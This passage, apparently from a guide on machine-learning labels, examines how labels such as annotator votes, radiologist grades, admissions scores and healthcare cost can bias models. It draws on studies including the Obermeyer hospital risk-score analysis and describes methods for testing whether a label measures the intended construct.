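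**A probability label**, also called a soft label, trains the model to answer 0.6. Three out of five is a very rough estimate of the share among all possible labellers, which could be anywhere from 15% to 95%, although these errors partly average out over similar comments. If the two dissenters misread the comment, the label also trains the model to be unsure where no careful reader would be.

**Expert adjudication** replaces the five labellers' opinions with an expert's. It makes most sense when the expert has something the labellers lacked, such as the full conversation or a written policy to apply. Otherwise the expert's own habits become the ground truth, and the record no longer shows that the labellers disagreed.

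**Separate models** preserve both views, but somebody must still combine their answers to act on the comment. Weighting the groups by headcount gives 0.6 again, weighting them equally gives 0.5, and deferring to the people the comment insults could give 0 or 1. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes such choices as ways of aggregating votes, which fits because no fact about the comment determines which to use. The groups need not be demographic. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters annotators by how much they agree.

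The choice can change which comments the system removes. If it removes comments that score above 0.65, it will remove comments of this kind when its model is trained on majority votes from panels of five, but keep them when the model is trained on probability labels.

### What happens when models train on split labels

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compared models trained on soft labels with models trained on majority labels, using three datasets. Only the labels and training settings differed. With soft labels, accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on a set of sentence pairs with 100 labels each, but did not change significantly on politeness ratings or ambiguous photographs. On all three datasets, the soft-label models came closer to the spread of human answers. The paper's summary gives the average improvement in this closeness as 32%, but its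 results work out at 13%, 16% and 32%. Some improvement was to be expected because the soft-label models were trained on that measure.

The results for hate speech are less encouraging. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, used posts that three crowd workers had each marked as hateful, offensive or normal:

| Training | Accuracy, labellers agree | Accuracy, labellers disagree | Confidence when wrong on hateful-or-offensive posts |
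|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.71 |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.65 |
| Separate output for each labeller, then averaged | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.50 |

The last column covers posts where the labellers disagreed only over whether the post was hateful or merely offensive. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that changing the training cannot fix the labels, and that developers should replace the three categories with a graded scale. The accuracy figures are weak evidence for this because a correct answer means agreeing with the majority. A model that gives the third labeller's answer is marked wrong even if that labeller's view is reasonable. Averaging the separate outputs also mixes the minority view with the majority's. The fall in confidence matters more, since a system can send uncertain cases to a person.

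The same study has some evidence that the labellers were not just careless, but often judged the same words differently. They had highlighted the words that justified their labels, and in 58% of the pairs where one chose "hateful" and the other "offensive", the highlighted words overlapped by more than half.

Soft labels helped more in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which looked for arguments with an unstated part. The share of implicit cases that the model found rose from 0.608 to 0.706, although the training objective changed along with the labels. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, the newer methods mostly changed which comments the model and the annotators agreed on, but overall agreement changed little. Together, the experiments do not suggest that a team should expect a large gain in accuracy. They do support keeping every individual label,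 because a team can always compute the majority later but cannot recover the individual labels from it.

### Asking the patient instead of the expert

Experts can agree on a label that misses part of what matters. Radiologists usually grade knee arthritis on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which doctors developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the United States report much more knee pain than white patients with the same grade, and many researchers had inferred that the extra pain came from causes outside the knee, such as stress.

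In 2021, a team of computer scientists, economists and public-health researchers tested this by changing the label from the radiologist's grade to the pain that the patient reported in the X-rayed knee. They trained a neural network to predict that pain on 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 patients and tested it on 11,320 X-rays from 1,295 other patients. Pain scores ranged from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning worse pain.

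| Comparison | Gap in pain between Black and other patients | Share of the gap explained |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 10.6 points | – |
| Patients with the same radiologist's grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
| Patients with the same score from the network | 6.1 points | 43% (95% interval 33% to 56%) |

The X-rays contained information about pain that the standard grade leaves out. In a simulation that kept the number of knees classed as severe the same, using the network's score instead of the grade raised the share of Black patients' knees that would qualify for surgery from 11% to 22%. The mix of patients in the training data mattered as well as the label. A network trained without any Black patients explained 2.3 times as much of the gap as the radiologist's grade, compared with an average of 4.9 times for networks trained on mixed groups of the same size.

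A patient's report is also an imperfect label. The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade, and the team could not tell which features of the knee it used. It might have recognised race from the image and predicted more pain because of it. The team found that the network's score still predicted pain among patients of the same race, so it did more than recognise race, but recognising race could have contributed to the 43%.

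Later work has used both kinds of label. *Machine learning models for clinical and structural knee osteoarthritis prediction*, a review, describes several models trained on patients' pain scores. One, by Guan and colleagues in 2022, predicts whether pain will worsen by at least nine points over four years. *KneeFS-Net* still uses the radiologists' consensus, which is reasonable for a tool meant to reproduce their grading but a poor basis for deciding whose pain should be treated.

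### When past evaluations are the only labels

An admissions office has nobody like the patient to ask, and it never learns how rejected applicants would have done, so a developer often has only earlier reviewers' scores to use as labels. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) proposes leaving those labels unchanged and restricting the model's inputs.

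They used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. Treating these scores as the truth, they created biased labels by adding an advantage averaging b points to men's scores and subtracting the same from women's. They varied b from 0 to 2.5. The usual way to feed applications to a model is through embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes from text. Isley and colleagues trained a regression on these and then compared its predictions for male and female versions of the same application, with names, pronouns and similar cues swapped. Their formula for the expected gap is

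gap = gap with unbiased labels + 2b × (change in the predicted probability that the applicant is a man).

The last factor was 0.91 because the embeddings revealed gender almost perfectly. The gap with unbiased labels was −0.64, slightly in women's favour. The male version should therefore score about 1.2 points higher with b = 1 and about 3.9 points higher with b = 2.5. At b = 2.5, admitting the top 20% selected almost no women. Removing names and pronouns was not enough, since a model could still predict gender from the edited text with an AUC of 0.81.

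Rubric embeddings replace those opaque numbers with answers to specific questions. The researchers and admissions staff drew up 396 items over several rounds, including grades in particular courses, years of work in each sector and how strongly a referee endorsed the applicant. A language model then filled in the items for each application. A model predicting gender from these answers reached an AUC of only 0.62. At every level of injected bias, the gap between the male and female versions stayed close to zero, and the admitted class had higher original scores than under any other method they compared.

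The ordinary embeddings predicted the biased labels better once the bias was large, but the rubric predicted the original scores better. A developer who had only the biased labels would see only the first result and choose the wrong model.

The comparison gives the rubric an advantage, because the researchers built it from the scoring guide that the officers had used to produce the "true" scores. They partly addressed this by repeating the test with first-year grades in quantitative courses. The rubric again picked stronger students, but those grades existed only for people who had enrolled. The study also covers a single programme, and nobody has checked whether a different language model would fill in the rubric the same way.

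A rubric cannot correct a bias that works through its own items. Isley and colleagues tested this by giving the advantage to business, economics and engineering majors, most of whom were men. Swapping the gender cues still made almost no difference to the predictions, so the model passed the audit. But as the advantage grew, the original scores of the admitted class fell, eventually below those of the class chosen with ordinary embeddings. The model had learned from the labels to give too much weight to the applicant's major, which was a legitimate item on the rubric.

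## When cost stood in for health need

Isley and colleagues knew how biased their admissions labels were because they had added the bias themselves, but developers of working systems rarely know how biased their labels are. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), examined an exception, a risk score that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The researchers had the score's inputs, outputs and the quantity it predicted, along with records of how ill the patients turned out to be.

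### How the hospital chose patients

"High-risk care management" gives patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and more primary care appointments. It is expensive, so hospitals offer it to few people and use software to find them. Ideally, the software would estimate how much each patient would benefit. That causal effect is hard to estimate, so health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most.

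The software used one year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, to predict the patient's total medical spending the next year. It did not use race. The hospital treated the prediction as a measure of need. It automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this kind to about 200 million Americans a year.

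The study covered insured primary care patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white.

### How an accurate prediction ranked sicker patients lower

Suppose a hospital spends $5,000 a year per chronic condition on its white patients and $4,000 on its Black patients, who find it harder to get care. A white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five both cost $20,000, so a model that predicts spending perfectly gives them the same score. If the programme takes everyone with a predicted cost of at least $20,000, Black patients need five conditions to qualify, while white patients need four. In general, if spending on each patient in a group is *a* times the patient's level of illness *H*, a cutoff of *c* dollars admits patients once *H* reaches *c*/*a*, so those in the group with the lower *a* have to be sicker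 to qualify. Leaving race out of the model does not prevent this, because past spending already indicates who gets less care.

In the data that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Among patients with the same specific illnesses, the gap was still $1,144. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. The overall averages hide this gap, because Black patients cost 12% more than white patients ($8,442 against $7,540) but had 58% more active chronic conditions.

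Insurance alone could not explain the difference, since everyone had it. Obermeyer and colleagues point to transport, work and childcare, as well as discrimination and distrust of doctors. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor.

The researchers simulated a correction to measure the effect on the programme. They replaced white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the next pair to swap was equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients whom the hospital would automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%. A better model might not produce that share, because the simulation swapped patients in only one direction and used the illnesses they actually had in the year being predicted, which no model could know in advance.

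### Why the accuracy checks found nothing

A standard check for bias asks whether people with the same score have the same average outcome in each group. If R is the score and Y the outcome, the condition is E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]. The answer depends on which outcome Y stands for:

| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Next year's spending, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
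| Next year's spending, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Black and White patients with the same score had similar spending, but Black patients had about one more medical condition each at the cutoff above which the hospital automatically puts patients forward. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker at a given score, so differences in how doctors recorded diagnoses don't fully explain the gap.

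The industry judged these tools on how well they predicted cost, as the Society of Actuaries did when it compared the ten most widely used ones, including this one. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified the product as Impact Pro, sold by UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum. New York regulators told the company to show that the product was not discriminatory or stop using it. UnitedHealth replied that the cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". The study supports that statement, but the hospital was using the cost prediction to decide who needed care.

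*Prediction of non-emergent acute care utilization and cost among patients receiving Medicaid* (2024) uses the same kind of check, testing for bias partly by comparing predicted with observed costs in each racial group. This is a sensible test of a cost forecast, but the 2019 score would have passed it.

### Three labels on the same data

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models in the same way, changing only the label. The first predicted total cost. The second predicted "avoidable" cost, meaning the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays. The third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest in the one-third of the data kept for testing.

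| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models' performance differs more than Obermeyer and colleagues suggest when they call it "notably similar" and stress how much the last column varies. The patients the third model picked had 41% more of the active chronic conditions than those the first model picked. They accounted for about a quarter less of total spending, but almost the same share of avoidable costs. A hospital that mainly wants to prevent emergencies would therefore give up very little by predicting illness.

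*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a 2025 re-analysis, reached a similar result with a different statistic, based on how readily a model learns from each group's records. The statistic differed clearly between Black and white high-risk patients under both cost labels, but not significantly under the chronic-condition label.

A count of chronic conditions is still a proxy. Doctors have to see patients to diagnose them, and Black patients in the study had fewer outpatient visits (4.31 a year against 4.94) despite being sicker, so the count probably misses more of their illness. If it does, the true gap is larger than the study measured.

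The hospital's doctors did not correct the problem when they reviewed the patients. Of those who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each percentile of the score, at the hospital's actual enrollment rates, would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health within each percentile would have given 26.9%. Obermeyer and colleagues credit the doctors with undoing a small part of the bias, but by the study's own test the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% could easily be chance (p = 0.83).

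The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the same data, inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Some improvement was to be expected, since the new label included health and the measure of bias counted illnesses, but a reduction this large shows that the developer could fix most of this fault without a new algorithm or new data. The study reports an experiment and a plan to build the changes into later versions, but doesn't show that hospitals received them.

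### Where cost is the right target

The cost label was already available because insurers record a cost for every claim. Cost is also measured in a single unit, whereas health has many dimensions and no agreed measure. The programme was also partly meant to save money. Many hospitals had signed contracts that made them bear some of the financial risk of their patients' care. Health spending is also very concentrated, with about 5% of Americans accounting for roughly half of the country's total, according to *Healthcare cost prediction for heterogeneous patient profiles using deep learning models* (2025).

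When an insurer wants to predict how much money it will need next year, spending is the construct itself, not a proxy. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) lists setting prices and holding reserves among the proper uses of such forecasts, but warns that predicted spending alone may be a poor way to decide who would benefit from more care. Total cost is not automatically the right target even when the aim is to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues note that care management does not reduce all kinds of spending. It works mainly by preventing health crises, and it raises spending on primary care and help at home, so avoidable cost is closer to what the programme can change.

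A spending forecast can also perpetuate an old inequality if it determines how much money goes to people's care. The American government pays private Medicare Advantage plans, which cover mainly older people, according to a formula that predicts each member's spending. If a group has received too little care in the past, a formula that predicts its spending accurately will pay plans too little to improve that care. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* describes two ways to adjust the formula to raise payments for such groups. The developers tested these adjustments on more than 4.3 million people and found no loss in predictive performance.

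### When fewer predictors work better

Some developers have only a biased label. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) proved that giving a model more inputs can hurt in this situation. Their result contradicts the usual advice to include every available input, on the view that extra data "can't hurt", as Julian Nyarko puts it in Stanford HAI's *How Bias Hides in ‘Kitchen Sink’ Approaches to Data* (2024).

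Suppose that, in the invented hospital, half the patients with each number of conditions are Black and half are white. A model given only the number of conditions predicts the average cost, which is $18,000 for four conditions and $22,500 for five. Its predictions are wrong by at least $2,000 for every one of these patients, but it always ranks the sicker patient higher. Adding past spending as an input would remove these errors but bring back the unfair ranking.

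For the general result, let Y be the true outcome and Y′ the proxy. The small model uses features X and predicts E[Y′ | X]. The full model adds features Z and predicts E[Y′ | X, Z]. The difference between their mean squared errors on the true outcome is

error of full model − error of small model = V − 2K.

V, which is never negative, is the variance in the proxy that Z explains beyond X. K is the average covariance between the full model's predictions and the true outcome among cases with the same X. Adding Z helps only if K is more than half of V. When the proxy is the true outcome, K equals V and adding Z never hurts. When Z affects the proxy but has no relation to the true outcome among cases with the same X, K is zero and the full model is worse by V.

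Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested this on a synthetic version of the hospital data, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. Both of their models predicted future cost. The full model used 150 predictors, covering current health, past spending and demographics (race, age and sex), and the small model used only the 128 that described current health. Whatever the size of the programme, the small model identified more of the patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the following year, and it selected more Black patients. Because the small model left out both past spending and demographics, the comparison does not show which of these predictors made the full model perform worse.

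A developer who judged the two models by how well they predicted cost would probably choose the wrong one. Choosing correctly requires a measure of the true outcome, at least for a sample of people, or an assumption about how the doubtful features relate to it. No such measure exists for criminal risk scores. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used 25,918 real felony cases to simulate who would reoffend, then tested leaving out whether the arrest happened in a heavily policed area. This improved predictions if people arrested there were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, but worsened them if those people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend.

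### Whether programmes still predict cost

Many care management programmes apparently rely on cost to choose patients. Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, write that programmes in Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, typically choose patients by predicted cost or predicted hospital and emergency use. A California health plan's policy for seriously ill children, *19.19-P Risk Stratification and Risk Assessment Process for CCS Policy* (2026), groups members into bands by "expected healthcare resource use". Both are descriptions from within the field, and neither shows what share of programmes rely on cost.

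California is moving its Medicaid programme, Medi-Cal, away from using cost to stand in for health need. The state's *Welfare and Institutions Code* calls for risk algorithms that consider how ill people are relative to the care they use, along with other factors "beyond cost and historical utilization". The state health care department's *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document* (2025) describes ten models, five for adults and five for children. They predict medical and psychiatric crises, social problems such as unstable housing, and underuse of care. For example, someone with a psychiatric diagnosis who stops refilling a prescription is underusing care, but would look healthier to a model trained to predict cost because their care costs less.

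In tests on past data, about 57% of the adults whom the models rated high-risk had at least one of the predicted outcomes within a year. The high-risk group included 23% of all adults who had such an outcome. The models use only claims and enrolment records, so a person whose illness no doctor has recorded can look healthy. The state sent health plans its *Submission Instructions for PHM Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering (RSST) Implementation Plans* on 31 July 2026, and it is too early to know whether patients are better off.

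Sheth and colleagues tested the hospitals' original assumption that the patients at greatest risk benefit most. A comatose patient on a ventilator will be expensive, but a care coordinator can do little for them. Someone who has just started insulin may cost less and gain more. In Washington State, one group of clinics kept ranking high-risk Medicaid patients by predicted hospital and emergency visits, while another switched to ranking them by how much the programme was predicted to reduce those visits. Only 20.4% of the patients in the top third of one ranking were in the top third of the other. The researchers estimated that the clinics that switched would otherwise have had 188 visits per 1,000 patient-months, and those clinics had 92 fewer.

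Halving visits by reordering a list would be remarkable, and there are reasons to doubt that the effect was so large. The researchers did not randomise the clinics, and all but one of the researchers work for Waymark, the company that ran the programme. Staff engaged only 31% of the patients. Those patients had an estimated 208 fewer visits per 1,000 patient-months, which accounts for about 64 of the overall reduction of 92. The order of a list is unlikely to have helped people whom staff never engaged, so unless the gap is statistical noise, something else probably differed between the clinics. The target also still measured care used, so a patient who was ill but could not get to a hospital would count as a success.

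## Testing whether a label measures what is wanted

Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault in the cost label because the hospital also had records of how ill its patients were. To find such a fault before a system goes live, a developer needs to know what can go wrong with a label and which checks would reveal it.

### Five sources of error

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, use the term "target variable bias" for any systematic gap between the outcome that decision-makers care about and the one in the data. They describe five sources:

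| Source | Example | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcome measurement error**: the record differs systematically from the construct | Re-arrest stands in for reoffending, although police arrest some groups more often for the same conduct | The record and a second measure of the construct disagree more for some groups |
| **Intervention effects**: the decision changes the outcome | Tutoring helps students who would otherwise have failed | Similar people have different outcomes depending on what somebody decided |
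| **Selective labels**: the outcome appears only after one of the possible decisions | An agency places a child in foster care only after investigating the case | The outcome is blank for everyone who got the other decision |
| **Selection bias**: past decisions favoured some kinds of people | Courts denied bail more often to some groups | People with recorded outcomes differ from the people the model will assess |
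| **Confounding**: something unrecorded affected both the decision and the outcome | A doctor reacts to a heart tracing that never reaches the database | It usually does not show, so the team has to ask the people who made the decisions |

Only measurement error matters when the decision has no effect on the outcome, as when a model judges whether an existing comment is toxic. The other four problems arise when the decision changes the outcome or determines whether anyone observes it. Researchers often assume that these problems are absent. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on people making decisions with a model's help. In 66 of them, the researchers treated the label as the true outcome, gave the person and the model the same information, and ignored any effect of the decision on the outcome.

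The harm from measurement error depends on its pattern. Let p be the true probability that a patient has a high medical need, α the share of low-need patients whom the label wrongly marks as high-need, and β the share of high-need patients whom it misses. The probability that the label says "high need" is then

(1 − β)p + α(1 − p).

If α and β are the same for everyone and add up to less than 1, this probability rises with p, so a model trained on the label still ranks patients correctly. But the rates can differ between people who received help and people who didn't. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, estimated them for the cost label in the hospital data. The last two columns follow from the formula:

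| | α | β | Label says "high need" if p = 20% | Label says "high need" if p = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients outside the care programme | 0.37 | 0.39 | 42% | 51% |
| Patients in the programme | 0.64 | 0.13 | 69% | 78% |

A patient in the programme with a 20% chance of high need looks worse than a patient outside it with a 60% chance. Correcting both groups with one pair of error rates would not fix this. The researchers think the rates differ because patients in the programme get closer supervision, which costs money. Another possible reason is that the hospital chose patients by predicted cost, so it would tend to enrol people who were expensive to treat but not very ill.

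### Accurate records of the wrong outcome

A label can be free of recording errors and still be wrong for the decision. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) gives an example from the 1990s, when Rich Caruana was working on models to help doctors decide whether to admit pneumonia patients to hospital or treat them as outpatients. The label was whether the patient died. Caruana's neural network predicted deaths well, with an AUC of 0.86.

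Another program, trained on the same data, produced rules that people could read, including one that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Doctors explained that they often sent patients with known asthma straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment kept more of them alive. The rule matched the records, but a hospital that followed it would have given asthmatic patients a low priority for the care that was saving them.

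The records showed deaths under the care each patient received, but the decision required knowing the risk under other conditions. Tal calls this gap "target specification bias". Cleaner labels would not have helped, because the death counts were already accurate, and a better proxy would not have helped either, because death was already the right kind of outcome. The child-welfare example had the same problem, since past investigations had made some children look safe.

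Tal describes the right target as mortality if all patients received the same quality of care, but this doesn't specify which care. If everyone went to intensive care, asthma might still look fairly harmless. To decide whom to treat at home, a doctor needs each patient's risk of dying if treated at home. Tal accepts that doctors may want a separate prediction for each treatment.

Diagnoses raise the same problem. A biopsy is a reliable test for skin cancer, but Black patients in the United States are typically diagnosed at a later stage, so biopsy results used to train a model may include few of their early cancers. The useful target is the diagnosis each patient would receive if testing were equally timely and reliable for everyone.

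Tal recommends learning from the science of measurement. The official definition of the second refers to a caesium atom free of outside disturbance, which no laboratory can provide. Physicists estimate how far each atomic clock departs from that ideal and include the uncertainty when they state its accuracy. Developers could likewise report a model's accuracy against the target doctors have in mind, as well as how often it matches the labels. This is harder in medicine because some of the necessary experiments can't be done. Physicists can vary the density of the atoms and work out what the clock would do at zero density, but a hospital can't withhold intensive care from asthmatic patients to measure how many would die without it. The estimate will therefore depend more on assumptions that nobody can test.

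### Outcomes that nobody sees

A bank learns whether an applicant repays a loan only if it lends the money, and a court learns whether a defendant would miss the trial only if it releases that person. Accuracy on the visible outcomes can therefore be misleading. Suppose a bank approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, and a model is right about 80% of those 600. The other 400 have no outcome, so the model's accuracy for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 48% to 88%.

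Comparing two rules can give a firmer answer, because a missing outcome affects both equally when they make the same decision. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, use this to ask whether a rule is on the "fairness-accuracy frontier". A rule is on the frontier if no other rule can lower the error rate for either of two groups, or narrow the gap between the groups' approval rates, without making another of these three measures worse.

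Their method fills in every missing outcome in the way that most favours the current rule, by assuming that its decision was right each time. Suppose a bank has a screening rule, but loan officers make the final decisions, so some people whom the rule would reject have received loans. With invented numbers for two groups of 500 applicants, the calculation looks like this:

| | Group A | Group B |
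|---|---|---|
| Current rule's errors where the outcome is known | 90 | 60 |
| New rule's errors where the outcome is known | 50 | 45 |
| People with no outcome whom the rules treat differently | 25 | 10 |
| Smallest possible reduction in errors | 15 | 5 |

Even if the current rule is right about all 25 disputed people in group A, the new rule makes 15 fewer errors (90 − 50 − 25). If the new rule also doesn't widen the gap in approval rates, the bank can conclude that it is better for both groups without knowing the missing outcomes. Liu and colleagues prove that if the current rule is off the frontier however the missing outcomes are filled in, a single alternative lowers both groups' errors in every case without widening the gap. If some way of filling them in puts the current rule on the frontier, the bank cannot rule out from the data that this rule is already among the best available.

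The proof requires that, for every kind of applicant, the bank has seen some who repaid and some who didn't, so it does not apply if the bank never lends to people with a certain profile. It also covers only yes-or-no outcomes, with accuracy measured by the error rate and fairness by the gap in approval rates. The team is still developing the statistical tools to use the method on a finite sample, and has yet to apply it to real cases.

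The full frontier can be estimated if there is no confounding, that is, if loan officers did not act on relevant information they left unrecorded. Each applicant whose outcome is known can then stand in for similar applicants whose outcome is not. For example, if the bank approved one in four applicants of a certain kind, each approved applicant counts four times.

### Expert review and other measures

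A team can test a label with little work by asking experts to review individual cases and then comparing the label with other measures of the construct. Comparing groups at equal scores, testing how sensitive the conclusions are to errors in the label, and measuring the real outcome usually take more work.

For the expert review, experts in the field judge a sample of cases without seeing the labels, and the team then investigates the cases where their judgments differ from the labels. The sample should include cases with very high and very low scores. In the pneumonia project, a doctor who opened the file of an asthmatic survivor would probably have noticed that the patient had received intensive care. Agreement with the experts doesn't prove that the label is right, since their judgments may contain the same errors.

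Guerdan and colleagues' *Ground(less) Truth* also recommends a thought experiment called the "Oracle Test", which other researchers devised for a child-welfare model. The team building a model imagines that it predicts the label perfectly and asks what concerns would remain. For example, a perfect forecast of pneumonia deaths would still have made asthmatic patients look safe. The test needs no data, so a team can use it before training a model.

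The next step is to train a model on one proxy and test how well it predicts others. Child-welfare agencies may record confirmed allegations, foster placements, repeat reports and hospital admissions. If a model trained on foster placements also predicts hospital admissions, its predictions more likely reflect danger to children than the agency's habits.

Agreement between measures is weaker evidence of their accuracy if they have a common source. Re-arrest and reconviction both begin with an arrest, so biased policing affects both. The Hui–Walter method, used in medical statistics, estimates the error rates of several imperfect tests without knowing any patient's true condition. The usual version assumes that the tests make their mistakes independently. If two tests tend to make the same mistakes, the method can underestimate their error rates.

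### Whether the model predicts something it shouldn't

A questionnaire for depression should not detect anxiety just as well, because the two may need different treatment. Psychologists call this requirement discriminant validity. Amanda Coston's *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* turns it into a statistical test for models that predict yes-or-no outcomes.

The developer first chooses one or more "permissible proxies", which are reasonable stand-ins for the construct, and an "impermissible proxy", such as race, which the model is not supposed to predict. The null hypothesis is that the model predicts the impermissible proxy at least as well as one of the permissible ones. With L for the loss on each outcome, this means

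E[L(impermissible)] ≤ E[L(permissible)] for at least one permissible proxy.

Rejecting this hypothesis counts as passing. The procedure is as follows:

1. For each outcome, use a held-out part of the data to fit a curve that turns the model's score into a probability of that outcome. This is called Platt scaling.
2. On new data, calculate the loss for every person and every outcome.
3. If there is one permissible proxy, subtract its loss from the impermissible proxy's loss for each person. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the size order of the differences, then shows whether they tend to be above zero.
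4. If there are several, rank each person's losses from lowest to highest and average the impermissible proxy's rank. With three permissible proxies, the average would be 2.5 if the four outcomes were interchangeable. Shuffling each person's losses many times shows how often chance alone gives an average as high as the real one.
5. If there are several models or impermissible proxies, apply stricter significance thresholds, since each extra test is another chance to pass by luck.

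Coston tried this on law school data. The main model used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible proxies were first-year grades, cumulative grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed the test for gender (p ≈ 0). Of gender and the three proxies, it predicted gender worst for 45.7% of students and best for only 2.4%. The test did not establish discriminant validity for race (p ≈ 1), which the model predicted best for 91% of students. A version trained to keep its scores from revealing race did no better.

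The race result partly reflects the share of students who were white, which was 93%. After step 1, a score containing no information would give every student a 93% chance of being white, for an average logarithmic loss of 0.25. For first-year grades, where half the students are above the median, the same score would have a loss of 0.69, so it would appear to predict race much better than grades. Coston presents the separate calibration as a way to remove such effects of base rates, but it does not remove this one.

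AUC does not depend on how common an outcome is, and it supports both conclusions about the main model. The model's AUC was 0.89 for race and 0.50 for gender, compared with 0.63 to 0.76 for the permissible proxies. The result for the version trained to hide race is harder to interpret, because the correlation between score and race fell from 0.39 to 0.10 but the test gave p ≈ 1 both times.

Averaging the ranks can also hide a failure on one permissible proxy. If the impermissible proxy came third of four for every student, its average rank would be 3 and the model would pass, even though the model predicted one permissible proxy worse than the impermissible one. A developer with several permissible proxies should therefore also test each one separately.

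Coston's other example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. In the data, from Broward County, Florida, the permissible proxy was re-arrest within two years, and the impermissible ones were being under 25 and being Black. The score failed for age (p ≈ 1). It narrowly failed for race, with a p-value of 0.025504 against a threshold of 0.025 after correction for two tests. It would have passed if Coston had tested race alone at the usual threshold of 0.05, so this result is very weak evidence either way. The AUCs were also close, at 0.70 for re-arrest, 0.69 for age and 0.68 for race. Even a clear pass would not have shown that re-arrest is a good measure of crime.

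The test limits only the risk of passing a bad model, so a failure is inconclusive. Suppose 80 of 100 models are sound and 20 are not. The test fails 19 of the 20 bad ones, but if the samples are small, it might also fail 40 of the 80 sound ones. Most of the 59 models that failed would be sound. Coston advises collecting more data first and, if the model still fails, going back to the choice of target. Adjusting the model until it passes would defeat the purpose of the test.

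### Comparing groups at equal scores

Comparing groups at equal scores exposed the fault in the health-cost label only when the researchers compared illness instead of cost. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D’Amour and Pfohl, 2024) also shows that the result can depend heavily on the outcome used. Its simulation had 10,000 cases with a known true outcome, two unbiased proxies and one biased proxy. A model trained on the biased proxy looked fair when checked against that proxy, but unfair when checked against the true outcome or the unbiased proxies. The gap between groups looked smaller on the noisier of the two unbiased proxies, so a small gap on a noisy measure is weak evidence of fairness.

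What a check on a proxy can prove also depends on whether the proxy is a result of the true outcome, as a diagnosis is of illness, or a cause of it, as high blood pressure can be of stroke. If the proxy is a result, and group membership affects it only through the true outcome, a gap between groups on the proxy means there is also a gap on the true outcome, but finding no gap on the proxy does not prove that there is none on the true outcome. If the proxy is a cause, and group membership affects the true outcome only through it, the absence of a gap on the proxy means there is none on the true outcome, but a gap on the proxy does not prove that there is one on the true outcome.

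Mhasawade and colleagues also used the synthetic version of the hospital data, first training a model to predict costs without race as an input. At the same score, White patients had higher costs than Black patients but fewer chronic conditions. Adding race as an input made the two groups' costs equal at the 55th percentile, the hospital's cutoff for a doctor's review. But the gap in chronic conditions grew, presumably because the model could now lower Black patients' scores to match their lower spending. A developer who checked only costs would think the change had made the model fairer.

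This approach needs at least one unbiased proxy. The team treated the count of chronic conditions as unbiased, although it depends on diagnosis, and left open how to find the bias when no unbiased proxy exists.

### How much error would change the conclusion

Sensitivity analysis is useful when there is no better measure. The team works out how large the error in the label would have to be to overturn a conclusion, instead of estimating the error itself.

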